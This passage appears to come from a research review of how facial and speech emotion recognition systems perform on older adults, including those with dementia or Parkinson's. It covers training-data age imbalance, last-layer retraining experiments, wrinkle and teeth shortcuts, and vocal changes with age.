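Most of this evidence concerns expressions that people make on request, and the findings for spontaneous ones are different. Fölster and colleagues concluded that older people are as expressive as younger ones when they relive a memory or watch a film. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* (Sato and Saito, 2024) lists nine studies that found no age difference in the strength of facial expressions, seven that found weaker expressions in older adults and four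 that found stronger ones, with one study in both of the last two groups. Even when their expressions are equally strong, older and younger people may show an emotion in different ways. In one study of women reliving past events, the older ones showed sadness mainly by lowering the head, while the younger ones also lowered their brows. A system that crops the image to the face and levels the eyes could easily miss the lowered head.

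Sato and Saito also examined how closely facial expressions match feelings. When people watched emotional films, frowning was linked to unpleasant feelings in both age groups, but less strongly in the older one. Only three studies have tested this kind of link. Two found it weaker in older adults, and the third, which measured how excited people felt rather than how pleasant the feeling was, found no difference. If the link really is weaker, even a perfect reading of an older person's face would be a poorer guide to their feelings than the same reading of a younger person's.

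### How much of the difficulty lies in the face

Wang measured how hard expressions are to recognise on older faces in two ways, neither of which uses the expression models. One uses the ratings that come with FACES, in which 154 people chose between six expressions. Their accuracy fell from 85% on young faces to 76% on older ones. The drop was 11 to 13 points for disgust, sadness, anger and neutral faces, but less than 2 for fear and happiness.

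The landmark classifier measures how far points on the face move from the same person's neutral photograph. Wang trained it on 36 people from one age group and tested it on others from the same group, repeating this over 20 random splits. It chose among five emotional expressions, so guessing would score 20%. Accuracy was 87.1% for young people and 78.8% for older people, a gap of 8.3 points with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 12.0.

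The landmark classifier ignores skin texture and uses each person's neutral face as its starting point, so wrinkles and a sagging resting face can't directly lower its score. The loss of accuracy with age therefore suggests that the movements themselves are harder to tell apart in older people, which supports the muscle side of the dispute. Errors in placing the landmarks were large, about a third of the size of the movements, but similar at all ages. A classifier trained on young people scored 75.9% on older people, only 2.9 points below the one trained on older people, so most of the loss does not come from training on the wrong age group.

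People and models found different photographs difficult, so people's 8.6-point loss cannot be assumed to explain most of the models' loss, which was 11.7 points for the AffectNet models and 16.3 for the RAF-DB models on the same six options. According to Wang's calculation, the photographs' difficulty for people accounts for 29% of the AffectNet models' age effect on neutral faces (interval 15% to 44%) and almost none of the RAF-DB models' age effect on anger, disgust and fear. These errors contribute most to the models' age gap, and the face itself is the smaller part of their cause.

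Wang also tested whether the models fail because older people pose more weakly. Wang measured intensity as the pixel change from the neutral photograph around the brows, eyes, cheeks, nose and mouth, divided by the change in the forehead and jaw to keep skin texture from inflating the score. Wang then sorted the photographs into six equal bins by intensity and compared age groups within each. The models misclassified older faces 1.3 to 2.4 times as often as younger ones in every bin, so weak posing does not explain the gap. However, raised brows also crease the forehead, which distorts the measure, and it captures how much a face changes but not whether the change has the right shape.

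Older people may also differ more from one another, which would make any single rule fit them less well. Wang found that older adults varied more than young adults in how they expressed anger, fear and happiness, but none of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Young adults varied more in how they expressed sadness, and that difference remained significant. Sadness was also the expression for which the average movement differed most between the age groups, which fits the earlier finding that older and younger women show sadness in different ways.

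### Dementia

FACES contains healthy volunteers, whereas many people in care homes have dementia. In *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations*, Taati, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found that software located facial landmarks less accurately in older people with cognitive impairment than in healthy older people. In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) extended the test to seven landmark programs. They used video images of 44 cognitively healthy older adults and 42 long-term care residents with dementia, taken while each person lay still and while a physiotherapist moved them to find painful areas.

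The researchers counted a program as successful on a face if its average landmark error was within 5% of the face's diagonal. All seven programs had lower success rates on people with dementia than on those without, by 8 to 22 percentage points. This gap was larger at the mouth, eyes and nose than at the brows and jaw. The table shows the four programs that the researchers then retrained on images from the same group of people. They always tested a program on someone it had not trained on.

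| Program | Healthy, as released | Dementia, as released | Healthy, retrained | Dementia, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAM | 87.8% | 71.7% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| CLNF | 71.9% | 63.4% | 87.8% | 75.9% |
| CFSS | 80.1% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 36.9% |
| FAN-2D | 81.5% | 61.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% |

In Asgarian and colleagues' study, retraining widened the accuracy gap between the two groups for CLNF and CFSS but narrowed it for AAM and FAN-2D, where it fell from about 20 points to 6 for FAN-2D. These figures only partly support their conclusion that retraining improves accuracy for both groups but can't reduce the gap. Wang used a landmark network from the same family as FAN-2D, which is a neural network, so Wang's finding that landmark errors are similar at all ages may not hold for people with dementia.

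The programs did much worse on side views. None placed the landmarks well on more than 45% of profiles in the healthy group or 38% in the group with dementia, and a camera on a care home wall will often film residents from the side. The researchers did not establish what about the faces of people with dementia causes the errors.

Errors in locating facial landmarks matter only if the face still shows what a person feels, and the evidence on this conflicts for people with dementia. *Detecting Dementia from Face-Related Features with Automated Computational Methods* reports that Asplund and colleagues found fewer and less clear facial signals in people with some types of dementia. *Predicting neuropsychiatric symptoms of persons with dementia in a day care center* states that people can still express emotions facially even in moderate to severe dementia. Pain is the best-studied case. Prkachin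 and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, cite a review of 37 studies in which the same few facial movements distinguished pain from no pain whether or not people had cognitive impairment. These movements include lowered brows, tightening round the eyes, and a raised upper lip or wrinkled nose.

OpenFace gave Ko's healthy older adults higher scores at rest for some of these movements. A pain detector that adds up such scores could therefore report some pain in an older person who has none, unless it first measures that person's neutral face.

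Newer work has not settled these questions, partly because there is little data. *SynPain* (2025) explains that care homes are often understaffed and hard for researchers to enter, and that privacy rules limit video sharing. It provides computer-generated faces, which can add variety but can't show how dementia alters real faces. A 2026 study, *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults*, links lower scores on a cognitive screening test to a difference in one mouth movement. The participants had no clinical diagnosis, and dental problems could also have affected the result.

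### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease reduces facial movement, which doctors call hypomimia or a "masked face". It ranges from less frequent blinking to a fixed expression (*The Story behind the Mask* traces the term to Charcot in 1860). It affects both deliberate and spontaneous expressions, so the reassuring evidence about healthy older people's spontaneous expressions does not apply to people with Parkinson's. *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson's disease* reports that clinicians saw reduced expression in 45% of newly diagnosed, untreated patients, while video analysis found it in 57%. The video analysis distinguished patients from healthy people with 78% accuracy.

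The reduction also affects reactions to other people. Livingstone, Vezer and colleagues (2016), in *Deficits in the Mimicry of Facial Expressions in Parkinson's Disease*, recorded the facial muscles of 27 patients and 28 people of similar age while they watched actors express emotions. People normally slightly copy such expressions without meaning to. The patients' smile muscles responded much less to happy faces, although none had depression.

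Observers often mistake the masked face of Parkinson's disease (hypomimia) for depression, according to *Automated Computer Vision Assessment of Hypomimia in Parkinson Disease*. Emotion recognition software could make the same mistake, or could label a contented person neutral for months. Depression is also common in Parkinson's disease, so staff can't dismiss such readings. Doctors use reduced blinking as a sign of hypomimia, but the healthy older adults in Ko's study also scored lower on blinking.

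In people with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's disease, facial movement can decline up to ten years before Parkinson's is diagnosed (*Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*). Software that tracks a resident's mood over several years could therefore record the start of the disease as a gradual loss of happiness.

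## Training on mostly younger faces, and what retraining corrects

People also find older faces harder to read, but most of the age gap that Wang measured comes from the models. The most likely cause is their training photographs, which show mainly younger adults. Retraining a small part of each model on older faces removes most of the gap, although so far only on photographs from a single studio.

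### Older faces in the training data

During training, a program adjusts a network to reduce its average error over all the photographs. If one photograph in a hundred shows an older person, getting older faces right barely lowers that average. Overall test accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose a test set has 990 photographs of younger people and 10 of older people, and a model classifies 80% of the younger faces correctly but only 30% of the older ones. Its overall accuracy is 79.5%, which hides the poor result on older faces.

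Real collections may be about this unbalanced. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) used software to estimate the ages of people in four sets of internet photographs: AffectNet, RAF-DB, Fer2013 and ExpW.

| Estimated age | Share of photographs in the four sets |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | 0.3% |
| 16–32 | 60.3% |
| 33–53 | 38.1% |
| Over 54 | 1.0% |

One per cent of the combined photographs is about 4,000. Most of these show happy or neutral faces, and no more than about 200 each show fear, surprise or disgust.

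The figures depend heavily on the age estimator. In *Domain Generalisation for Apparent Emotional Facial Expression Recognition across Age-Groups*, Poyiadzi, Shen and colleagues (2021) estimated ages by another method and had 20,600 training photographs of people aged 60 to 85 from AffectNet alone. Hosseini and colleagues' figure implies about a fifth as many photographs of people over 54 in all four sets combined. At least one of the estimates must be far off, so the number of older people in AffectNet is uncertain.

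Large collections gathered automatically from the internet generally lack demographic labels, according to *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025). AffectNet's creators used age terms in their internet searches but published no age labels, and *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* (2022) calls any label added later a proxy. *AffectNet+* (2024) supplies an age for each training and validation image, but a model estimated those ages. RAF-DB has age labels in five bands, according to *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (Xu, White and colleagues, 2020). One band covers ages 40 to 69, so a developer can separate out people aged 70 and over but not people aged 60 and over.

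Scarce data can also make a model look fair. Hosseini and colleagues trained seven networks on the four sets and scored how unequally each treated different groups, from 0 for equal treatment to 100. The scores were lower for age (6.5 to 11.6) than for gender (12.7 to 19.0) and race (20.2 to 28.3), and the researchers concluded that performance was relatively fair across ages. This is weak evidence for older people, because if 1% of the 22,858 test photographs showed people over 54, only about 230 photographs did, again mostly with happy or neutral expressions. The group also includes people 15 years younger than the youngest person in the older group of FACES.

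### Retraining only the last layer

Wang tested whether the networks fail to pick up the relevant information from older faces, or pick it up and then use it badly. The experiment had four steps:

1. Wang froze each of the five networks, so that the features it had learned could not change.
2. The frozen network converted every FACES photograph into its usual row of numbers.
3. Wang trained a new final layer on those numbers three times: on 36 young people, on 36 older people, and on 18 of each. At 12 photographs per person, each version learned from 432 photographs.
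4. Wang tested all three versions on the same people, none of whom had been in the training group, and repeated the procedure with 20 random divisions of the participants.

The three versions use the same features and amount of training data, so any difference between them comes from the age of the training faces. The table shows their accuracy on older people.

| Model | Original training | New layer trained on young | Half and half | Trained on older | Gain, older over young (95% interval) |
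|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS | AffectNet | 87.8% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 6.1 points (3.8 to 8.3) |
| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 86.6% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 7.1 points (5.1 to 9.8) |
| QCS | RAF-DB | 78.2% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 10.9 points (8.3 to 13.6) |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 73.7% | 84.7% | 87.4% | 13.7 points (11.4 to 16.0) |
| NLA | RAF-DB | 74.5% | 81.3% | 83.2% | 8.8 points (5.8 to 12.8) |

A layer trained only on young faces reproduced the age gap, with 94% to 98.5% accuracy on young people's photographs and 11 to 21 points less on older people's. After training on older faces, each model's accuracy on the two age groups differed by at most about 4 points. The half-and-half mix, with only 18 older people, achieved 93% or 94% of the gain for the AffectNet models and 76% to 80% for the RAF-DB models.

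Training only on older faces reduces accuracy on young ones. Since accuracy for the two age groups ended within about 4 points, the RAF-DB models must have lost at least 3 points on young people compared with a layer trained on young faces, and NLA about 7. A care home whose software also reads the faces of staff and visitors would probably do better with the mixed version.

The experiment shows that the frozen features already contain the information a classifier needs to recognise emotion in older faces. Wang varied the regularisation, which limits how closely the layer can fit its training photographs, and every model gained 5 to 15 points at every setting.

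The retraining results do not show why the released models perform poorly on older faces. Older people may have been too rare in the original training data, or studio portraits may be too unlike internet photographs. The results suggest that the second cause matters a great deal. As released, the RAF-DB version of QCS classified 62.6% of older faces correctly. With a new layer trained only on young FACES participants, it classified 78.2% correctly. Part of this gain probably came from dropping the seventh option, surprise, and the rest from adapting to the studio photographs. Across the five models, training the new layer on young faces added 9 to 28 points to accuracy on older faces, and replacing the young faces with older ones added another 6 to 14.

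Each set of photographs also has its own peculiarities. Hosseini and colleagues trained a network to tell which of their four sets a photograph came from, and it was very accurate for three of them. A network trained to recognise expressions on the three sets other than AffectNet scored 57.0% on new photographs from those sets, but 45.9% on AffectNet.

Wang notes that separating the two causes would require refitting the last layer on RAF-DB and AffectNet photographs with controlled mixes of ages. Wang did not do this because access to both collections is restricted.

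Training and testing both used FACES, so the gains may not carry over to a care home. The new layer learned the studio's lighting, the head position and how volunteers aged 69 to 80 pose, all of which the test photographs shared. High scores from other studies that fine-tune on FACES may not carry over either. *Transfer Learning Through Adaptive Fine-Tuning and Attention Mechanism Framework* (2025) reports 95.47% for a small network with an added module that gives more weight to the most informative features. Wang came within 2 percentage points of that on older faces by replacing one layer. A buyer who sees such a figure should ask how the software performed on people and cameras not used in training.

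### Model design, image quality and cropping

The age gap remained when Wang tested other explanations, though some of those results are less certain than others. Wang tested AffectNet and RAF-DB versions of both QCS and POSTER++ to estimate separately how the training collection and the design changed the gap. The collection changed it by 1.6 points and the design by 1.8, and both intervals included zero. The interval for the collection ran from −7.0 to +3.3, so a sizeable effect is still possible. When Wang ignored the surprise output, QCS had a gap 4.6 points smaller than POSTER++ among the RAF-DB versions but 1.4 points larger among the AffectNet versions.

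Wang found that the odds of an error were 1.8 to 3.2 times as high on older faces as on young ones before adjusting for image quality (lighting, contrast, colour and face size), and 1.5 to 3.4 times as high afterwards. Adjusting for face size is useful because the detector drew boxes about 9% larger around older faces, which may have given them a slightly looser crop.

Cropping had the largest effect. Leaving a margin of 0.3 around the face lowered the RAF-DB models' accuracy on young faces by roughly two to three times as much as age did, although the age gap itself hardly changed. Connecting one of these models to a different face detector could therefore reduce accuracy more than age does. This is much easier to fix than the age gap, since the installer only has to crop faces the way the training photographs were cropped.

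### Correcting for age during training

Gaya-Morey and colleagues tried to reduce the gap using the photographs already in AffectNet. They first estimated each person's age with a network called MiVOLO, whose average error on standard tests is about 5 years. They then compared three methods against ordinary training, which already gave extra weight to rare expressions.

The first method, age-weighted loss, gives every training photograph a weight that depends on both its expression s and its age group a:

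w(s,a) = N_min / N(s,a)

Here N(s,a) is the number of training photographs with that expression in that age group, and N_min is the smallest of these numbers. Suppose there are 40,000 photographs of happy adults and 50 of disgusted older people, the smallest group. Each disgusted older face gets a weight of 1 and each happy adult face 0.00125. The two groups then count equally in total, and a mistake on one disgusted older face counts as much as mistakes on 800 happy adult faces. But a wrong label on one of those 50 faces also counts 800 times as much.

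In the second method, joint prediction, the network estimates the person's age as well as the expression. Both outputs use the same features, which pushes the network to learn what ageing looks like. Users don't have to supply an age.

The third method gives the network the age as an extra input. A layer shortens the row of features, the program adds the age to it as one more number, and the final layer predicts the expression from the result. This method requires the person's age, which a care home could supply from its records. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also applied age weighting in the second and third methods, so their results don't show what joint prediction or an age input would do alone.

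The table gives the change in macro F1 compared with ordinary training, averaged over five runs. The older people are again the 57 in FACES.

| Method | Network | Change, older people | Change, adults 18–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-weighted loss | MobileNetV3 | +0.029 | −0.027 |
| Age-weighted loss | Swin Transformer | +0.051 | +0.016 |
| Age-weighted loss | ConvNeXt | +0.061 | +0.008 |
| Joint prediction | MobileNetV3 | +0.047 | −0.021 |
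| Joint prediction | Swin Transformer | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Joint prediction | ConvNeXt | +0.041 | −0.005 |
| Age as input | MobileNetV3 | +0.053 | −0.019 |
| Age as input | Swin Transformer | +0.029 | −0.003 |
| Age as input | ConvNeXt | +0.045 | +0.002 |

Eight of the nine combinations of network and method raised scores for older people. Those scores varied between runs by 0.01 to 0.04 (one standard deviation), so the smaller differences between methods mean little. The simplest method, age-weighted loss, gave the best result. With it, ConvNeXt reached 0.81 on older people, and its gap to adults shrank from 0.092 to 0.038. Almost all of the drop in adults' scores came from MobileNetV3, by far the smallest network, which lost about 0.02 to 0.03 with every method.

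Retraining most improved the recognition of neutral faces, which age had affected worst. The best version of each network mistook far fewer older neutral faces for sad or angry ones, and fewer sad faces for disgusted ones. However, ConvNeXt scored slightly lower on older people's fear, disgust and anger, and MobileNetV3 lost most on anger. Swin Transformer kept its scores on all three. Software meant to spot distress needs to recognise fear and anger, so its supplier should report scores for these expressions separately as well as the average.

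These gains are smaller than Wang's but are better evidence that a correction can carry over to new photographs, because the networks were trained on internet pictures and tested on studio portraits. The choice of training collection may still matter more than the method. According to Gaya-Morey and colleagues, Huang and others (2024) trained a network on RAF-DB with separate features for each age group, which raised its accuracy on the older FACES participants from 57.9% to 67.8%. All three AffectNet networks had F1 scores of 0.73 or more before any correction. F1 and accuracy should be close here because each expression has the same number of photographs.

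### Earlier studies of training across ages

According to Wang, Park and others trained separate models on the faces of children and adults in a 2022 study, so their results provide little evidence about older people. The study is often cited, including in a review by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, as evidence that training for a specific age group improves accuracy by 22%.

In 2021, Poyiadzi and colleagues divided AffectNet into five groups by estimated age. They trained a network on all five groups, then on four at a time, keeping the total number of photographs the same. The table shows accuracy on people aged 60 to 85.

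| Age group left out of training | Accuracy on ages 60–85 |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| 60–85 | 60% |
| 50–60 | 56% |
| 40–50 | 56% |
| 30–40 | 58% |
| 18–30 | 57% |

Leaving the oldest group out of training harmed results for that group less than leaving out any other group did, which makes little sense if older faces need older training examples. However, the test set had only 169 photographs of people aged 60 to 85, so each figure is uncertain by about 7 points either way, and Poyiadzi and colleagues call the group anomalous. Their results for the other groups are more informative. Leaving out an age group tended to harm results for neighbouring ages most. In seven of eight comparisons, training on four age groups instead of three improved results for an age group left out of training.

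Researchers disagree about whether a network should use age or ignore it. Poyiadzi and colleagues compared five methods, and the best one trains the network to produce features from which a second network can't tell the age group. It averaged 58% on the groups left out of training, against 55% for ordinary training. In 2020, Xu and colleagues found that removing information about age, gender and race gave fairer results on RAF-DB than supplying it as an input, but RAF-DB has too few older faces to settle whether this holds for older people. Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that removing age makes the network less able to allow for how ageing changes a face. Their results support giving the network age information, but they did not test removing it.

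### Teeth, wrinkles and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue, such as visible teeth, that often accompanies a label in the training photographs without being a reliable sign of the emotion. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) marked whether teeth were visible in 3,500 AffectNet photographs, 500 for each of seven expressions. Teeth were visible in 378 of the 500 happy faces but only 112 of the 500 neutral ones.

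They then tested ten general-purpose models that accept images and text, along with one network built to recognise facial expressions. Nearly all did better when teeth were visible. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o), had an unweighted average recall of 0.56 with visible teeth and 0.45 without. The expression network's recall fell from 0.46 to 0.39. They also asked GPT-4o-mini whether teeth were visible. When it wrongly said yes, its recall dropped to 0.33 and it labelled most of the faces happy, including every surprised one.

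Tsangko and colleagues did not sort their results by age. Such a model could plausibly rate older people as less happy if they have lost teeth or smile with closed lips to hide dentures. This problem doesn't appear in the FACES results, where Wang's models recognised happiness almost perfectly at every age. But people smiling for a photographer may well show their teeth more than a resident who is quietly pleased, so a fair test would need closed-mouth smiles from older people.

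Relying on wrinkles is a more worrying shortcut. Tsangko and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to describe the features of each face and rate its valence from −1 to 1. They estimated that forehead wrinkles were associated with a rating 0.39 lower, the largest decrease for any feature, while raised eyebrows were associated with a rating 0.64 higher. Forehead lines on a young face often come from a frown, so this rule is reasonable for young people, but it would make a 75-year-old with permanent lines look unhappy even when their expression is neutral. The study measured only an association, and newer models may behave differently.

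The AffectNet models' tendency to label older neutral faces sad or angry fits this explanation. Gaya-Morey and colleagues similarly suggest that their networks labelled some sad older faces disgusted because deeper folds round the nose and mouth may resemble the creases that signal disgust in a younger face. Wang, however, states that the study's results contradict the wrinkle explanation. The refitting results count against the idea that wrinkles hide an expression from the network, because a new last layer could classify expressions well from the same features. But they are compatible with the idea that the original last layer mistook wrinkles for a frown, since a layer trained on older faces would learn to ignore wrinkles. The RAF-DB models lost far less accuracy on neutral faces, so if wrinkles do act as a shortcut, the strength of the effect depends on the training photographs. Researchers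 could test this by adding wrinkles to a young neutral face, leaving its shape unchanged, and checking whether the label changes.

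## Ageing voices and speech emotion recognition

As with older faces, an older person's normal voice can seem to express an emotion. Many people speak more slowly and less steadily as they age, and software trained on younger speakers could misclassify this as sadness. Researchers have measured these vocal changes in some detail, but there is less evidence on how much they lower the accuracy of speech emotion recognition, and much of it comes from a handful of actors.

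### How the voice changes with age

The vocal folds become thinner and stiffer with age as collagen builds up in them, and the muscle inside them shrinks, according to *The Effect of Oxidative Stress on the Human Voice*. Up to 30% of people over 65 have a voice problem that affects their quality of life.

Rojas, Kefalianos and Vogel (2020), in *How does our voice change as we age?*, reviewed 47 studies of healthy adults over 50 and pooled measurements from 1,475 people. People in their eighties had a higher pitch than people in their sixties. They also had more jitter and shimmer (less steady pitch and loudness) than people in their sixties or seventies. Listeners rated older voices as rougher, breathier, more strained and less stable. Rojas and colleagues drew only cautious conclusions because the studies used different equipment and often described their participants poorly.

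The rise in pitch probably comes mostly from men. *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans* measured people aged 18 to 93 reading aloud. Women's pitch fell by about 26 hertz between their twenties and age 60 and then stayed level, while men's stayed level until about 60 and then rose. Menopause accounts for part of the fall in women's pitch. A meta-analysis, *What Voice-Related Metrics Change With Menopause?*, found that women's speaking pitch was 0.94 semitones lower after menopause, a difference too small for most listeners to notice, and that jitter and shimmer did not reliably change.

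The table gives the size of these changes where studies report it. Its last column is an inference from the usual pattern in speech, in which anger and excitement raise pitch, loudness and speed, and sadness lowers them.

| Measure | Typical change with age | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch, women | 223 Hz at 20–30, 197 Hz at 60, then stable | Calm or sad |
| Pitch, men | 124 Hz until about 60, 137 Hz at 90 | Tense or excited |
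| Jitter, men | 0.81% in their fifties, 0.95% in their sixties, 1.55% in their seventies | Strained or angry |
| Shimmer, men | 3.82%, 4.32% and 5.13% in the same decades | Strained or angry |
| Speaking rate | Falls, to about 3.6 syllables a second at 65–75 | Sad or tired |
| Pauses | Longer and more frequent in some people | Sad or hesitant |
| Loudness | Weaker voice in some people | Calm or sad |

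With age, pitch falls by about 2.1 semitones in women and rises by about 1.7 in men, so it could mislead a classifier in opposite directions for the two sexes. A developer who pooled men and women might see almost no average shift with age and conclude that pitch would not cause errors.

The jitter and shimmer figures are the weakest in the table. They come from Santos and Brasolotto's study, printed in *Abstracts of the Works Presented at the 16th Academic Conference*, of 161 Brazilians aged 50 to 79 who held the vowel "a" for three seconds. The differences between decades were not statistically significant, and the women showed no such rise. The direction agrees with Rojas and colleagues' result for people in their eighties, whom the Brazilian study did not include.

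Researchers agree that speech slows with age but disagree about when this begins. *Motor–Speech Performance in Very Old Speakers* cites two studies that found a difference in speaking rate as early as age 40 to 45. *Many Changes in Speech through Aging* links longer and more frequent pauses to difficulty finding words, so an older person searching for a name may sound much like one who is sad.

The evidence on loudness here is self-reported. According to *Voice and Temporal Auditory Processing in Elderly People*, between 4.8% and 29.1% of people aged 60 or over complain of voice symptoms, and poor projection is a common one. Loudness is also the easiest measure to get wrong, because a soft voice and a distant microphone produce the same low reading.

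People also associate flat intonation with sadness, but these measurements don't show that healthy ageing flattens speech. In the Brazilian study, men's pitch varied more with each decade, though this reflects how steadily they held one vowel, not how much their pitch moved in conversation. An older person with a monotonous voice may have always spoken that way, or may have a disease such as Parkinson's.

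### Scoring a speaker against their own baseline

A program can allow for an unusual voice by comparing each recording with the same person's ordinary speech. The usual method is to subtract an average from each measurement and divide by the standard deviation:

score = (measurement − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose an 82-year-old woman normally speaks slowly and softly, with little variation in pitch, but talks with more energy when her granddaughter visits. A program averages three scores and reports low arousal below −0.5 and high arousal above +0.5. The result depends on whose mean and standard deviation the program uses to calculate the scores. The numbers in this example are invented.

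| Measure | This clip | Population mean (SD) | Score against population | Her own mean (SD) | Score against herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate, syllables per second | 3.8 | 4.5 (0.6) | −1.2 | 3.5 (0.3) | +1.0 |
| Loudness, decibels | 63 | 65 (4) | −0.5 | 60 (2) | +1.5 |
| Pitch variation, semitones | 2.3 | 3.0 (0.8) | −0.9 | 2.0 (0.4) | +0.8 |
| Average | | | −0.8 | | +1.1 |

She sounds subdued compared with the population but lively compared with her own usual speech. On a bad day she might speak at 3.1 syllables a second and 57 decibels, with a pitch variation of 1.6 semitones. Her average would then be −2.0 against the population and −1.3 against her own usual speech, both low. The program with population norms reports low arousal on both days, so staff could not use it to tell them apart.

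Systems with learned features have no separate number for speaking rate, but a developer can still adjust for how a speaker usually sounds by subtracting that speaker's average feature vector from each new one.

In *Sentiment recognition of Italian elderly through domain adaptation on cross-corpus speech dataset* (2022), Gasparini and Grossi trained a classifier on English-speaking actors aged 20 to 59 and then adapted it to six young Italian actors, using 88 voice measurements and three categories (positive, neutral and negative). The macro F1 on the Italians was 35% without adaptation and 44% when the classifier was adapted to five of the actors and tested on the sixth. It rose to 85% when the adaptation clips included other sentences by the person being tested, which suggests how much adapting to the speaker's own voice can help.

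This goes further than a baseline, since the program learned from clips of the speaker already labelled with emotions. Gasparini and Grossi also point out that the speakers were actors, who may perform an emotion the same way in every sentence. When Gasparini and Grossi ran the same comparison on six English-speaking actors over 60, scores were about 62% without adaptation and no higher with it, whether or not the adaptation clips included the speaker. They suggest that professional actors over 60 may not sound very different from younger ones. There is good reason to expect baselines to help older people, but these experiments did not test that directly.

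If staff record a baseline while a new resident is depressed, the program will treat depression as that person's normal state and may report a return to ordinary mood as excitement. Updating the baseline every month would allow for changes in the voice with age, but would also hide a slow decline in mood. A care provider could keep both the first and latest recordings and compare new speech with each.

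### Hearing loss, speech disorders and short audio windows

People control their voices partly by listening to themselves. According to *Voice and Temporal Auditory Processing in Elderly People*, hearing disorders disturb this feedback and with it the control of pitch, jitter and shimmer. A resident with hearing loss could therefore speak with an unsteady pitch whatever their mood. Comparing their recordings with their own baseline would remove much of the resulting error in emotion recognition, as long as they wear a hearing aid in every recording or in none.

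Dysarthria is slurred, slow or irregular speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. *Perceptual and Acoustical Features of Dysarthria in Essential Tremor* measured the speech of 15 people with essential tremor, a common movement disorder. On average they spoke 3.5 syllables a second, almost the same as healthy people aged 65 to 75. But individual rates ranged from 1.9 to 4.8, and five people were slower than the typical range. That range covers one standard deviation either side of the average, so about one in six healthy people would also fall below it.

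Alzheimer's disease slows speech more consistently. The meta-analysis *Acoustic Speech Analysis in Alzheimer’s Disease* found that patients spoke more slowly than healthy people, in stretches 0.57 seconds shorter, and had more breaks in the voice. The length of pauses did not reliably differ between the two groups.

Slow or broken speech can still carry emotion. Ben-Dom, Watson and McCann (2025), in *Introducing EMOPARKNZ*, recorded 13 New Zealanders with Parkinson's disease expressing excitement, anger, happiness, sadness and a neutral state. Pitch, loudness and speaking rate still differed between the emotions. Emotion recognition based on changes in each person's own voice might therefore work for such speakers, although 13 people are too few to show how accurate it would be.

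Many systems cut the sound into windows of fixed length, which adds another difficulty for slow speakers. The virtual coach that Palmero and colleagues tested used three-second windows, and Gasparini and Grossi suggest about two seconds for a system that has to respond quickly. Someone who speaks 4.8 syllables a second fits about 14 into three seconds, while someone who speaks 1.9 fits fewer than six, perhaps two or three words. The classifier therefore gets much less of the slower speaker's intonation in each window.

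Silence makes this worse. Because the coach's program averages its numbers over the whole window, a 1.2-second pause makes up 40% of the result. If pauses went with low mood in the training recordings, a long search for a word would push the result toward low mood. The developer could leave out the silences, but would lose whatever they reveal about mood. Cutting the recording at pauses for breath, as Fournier and colleagues did with French older adults, keeps each statement whole, but the system then has to handle clips of very different lengths.

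A voice assistant also has to decide when a person has finished speaking. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, that systems assume a typical pause length and so cut off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. The emotion classifier then receives only part of the sentence, and the resulting errors repeatedly affect the same people.

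### Older people in emotional speech collections

A classifier could learn what a normal older voice sounds like if its training data included enough older speakers, but few datasets do. *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases* (Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2021) covers 130 emotion datasets published between 1996 and 2020, of which 55 held only sound and 27 held sound and video. Only 49 of the 130 gave the age range of the people recorded, and in those the oldest person was, on average, 44.6 years old. Children and people aged 65 or over appeared in the fewest datasets.

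These figures can't give an exact share for people over 65, because 81 of the datasets reported no age range. A dataset counts as including older people even if it has only one speaker aged 65. *SER_AMPEL* (2023) also found that older people were rarely present in the 46 speech emotion datasets it reviewed. In *Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (2023), the average age of participants was between 20 and 30 in all but one of the datasets that reported it. The often-quoted figure that five of 92 datasets include people over 65 comes from *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) and refers to datasets of face photographs and video.

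The shortage extends to Arabic. *Arab Voices* (2026) found that only six Arabic speech datasets of any kind gave speakers' ages, and that the vast majority of those speakers were under 40.

Most recordings of older people have no emotion labels. *SeniorTalk* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 55.5 hours of conversation between 202 Chinese speakers aged 75 to 85. Annotators marked the words, the strength of the accent, overlapping speech and sounds such as laughter, but not emotion. *WildElder* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains older people's Mandarin from online videos, with labels for age, gender and accent. Seven of the 12 earlier collections that Chen and colleagues list consist of people reading aloud, which gives little emotion to label. Adding emotion labels to the conversations would probably be quicker than recording hundreds of new speakers over 75, although annotators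 would still have to judge what each person was feeling or showing.

### Training across ages and languages

Researchers began to test systems on older speakers in earnest around 2020. That year's Computational Paralinguistics Challenge (ComParE), where teams compete using the same recordings, included a task on the emotions of older German speakers telling stories. Teams had to classify each story's valence and arousal as low, medium or high. Because all the speakers were older, the task could not show whether accuracy differs by age.

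Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) compared speech emotion recognition across age groups and languages in *Cross-Lingual Cross-Age Group Adaptation for Low-Resource Elderly Speech Emotion Recognition*. Their benchmark, BiMotion, combines six collections of English and Mandarin speech and divides the speakers into adults aged 20 to 59 and people aged 60 or over. They took a model pretrained on 53 languages, retrained it on different mixtures of these recordings, and measured its performance by weighted F1 score out of 100.

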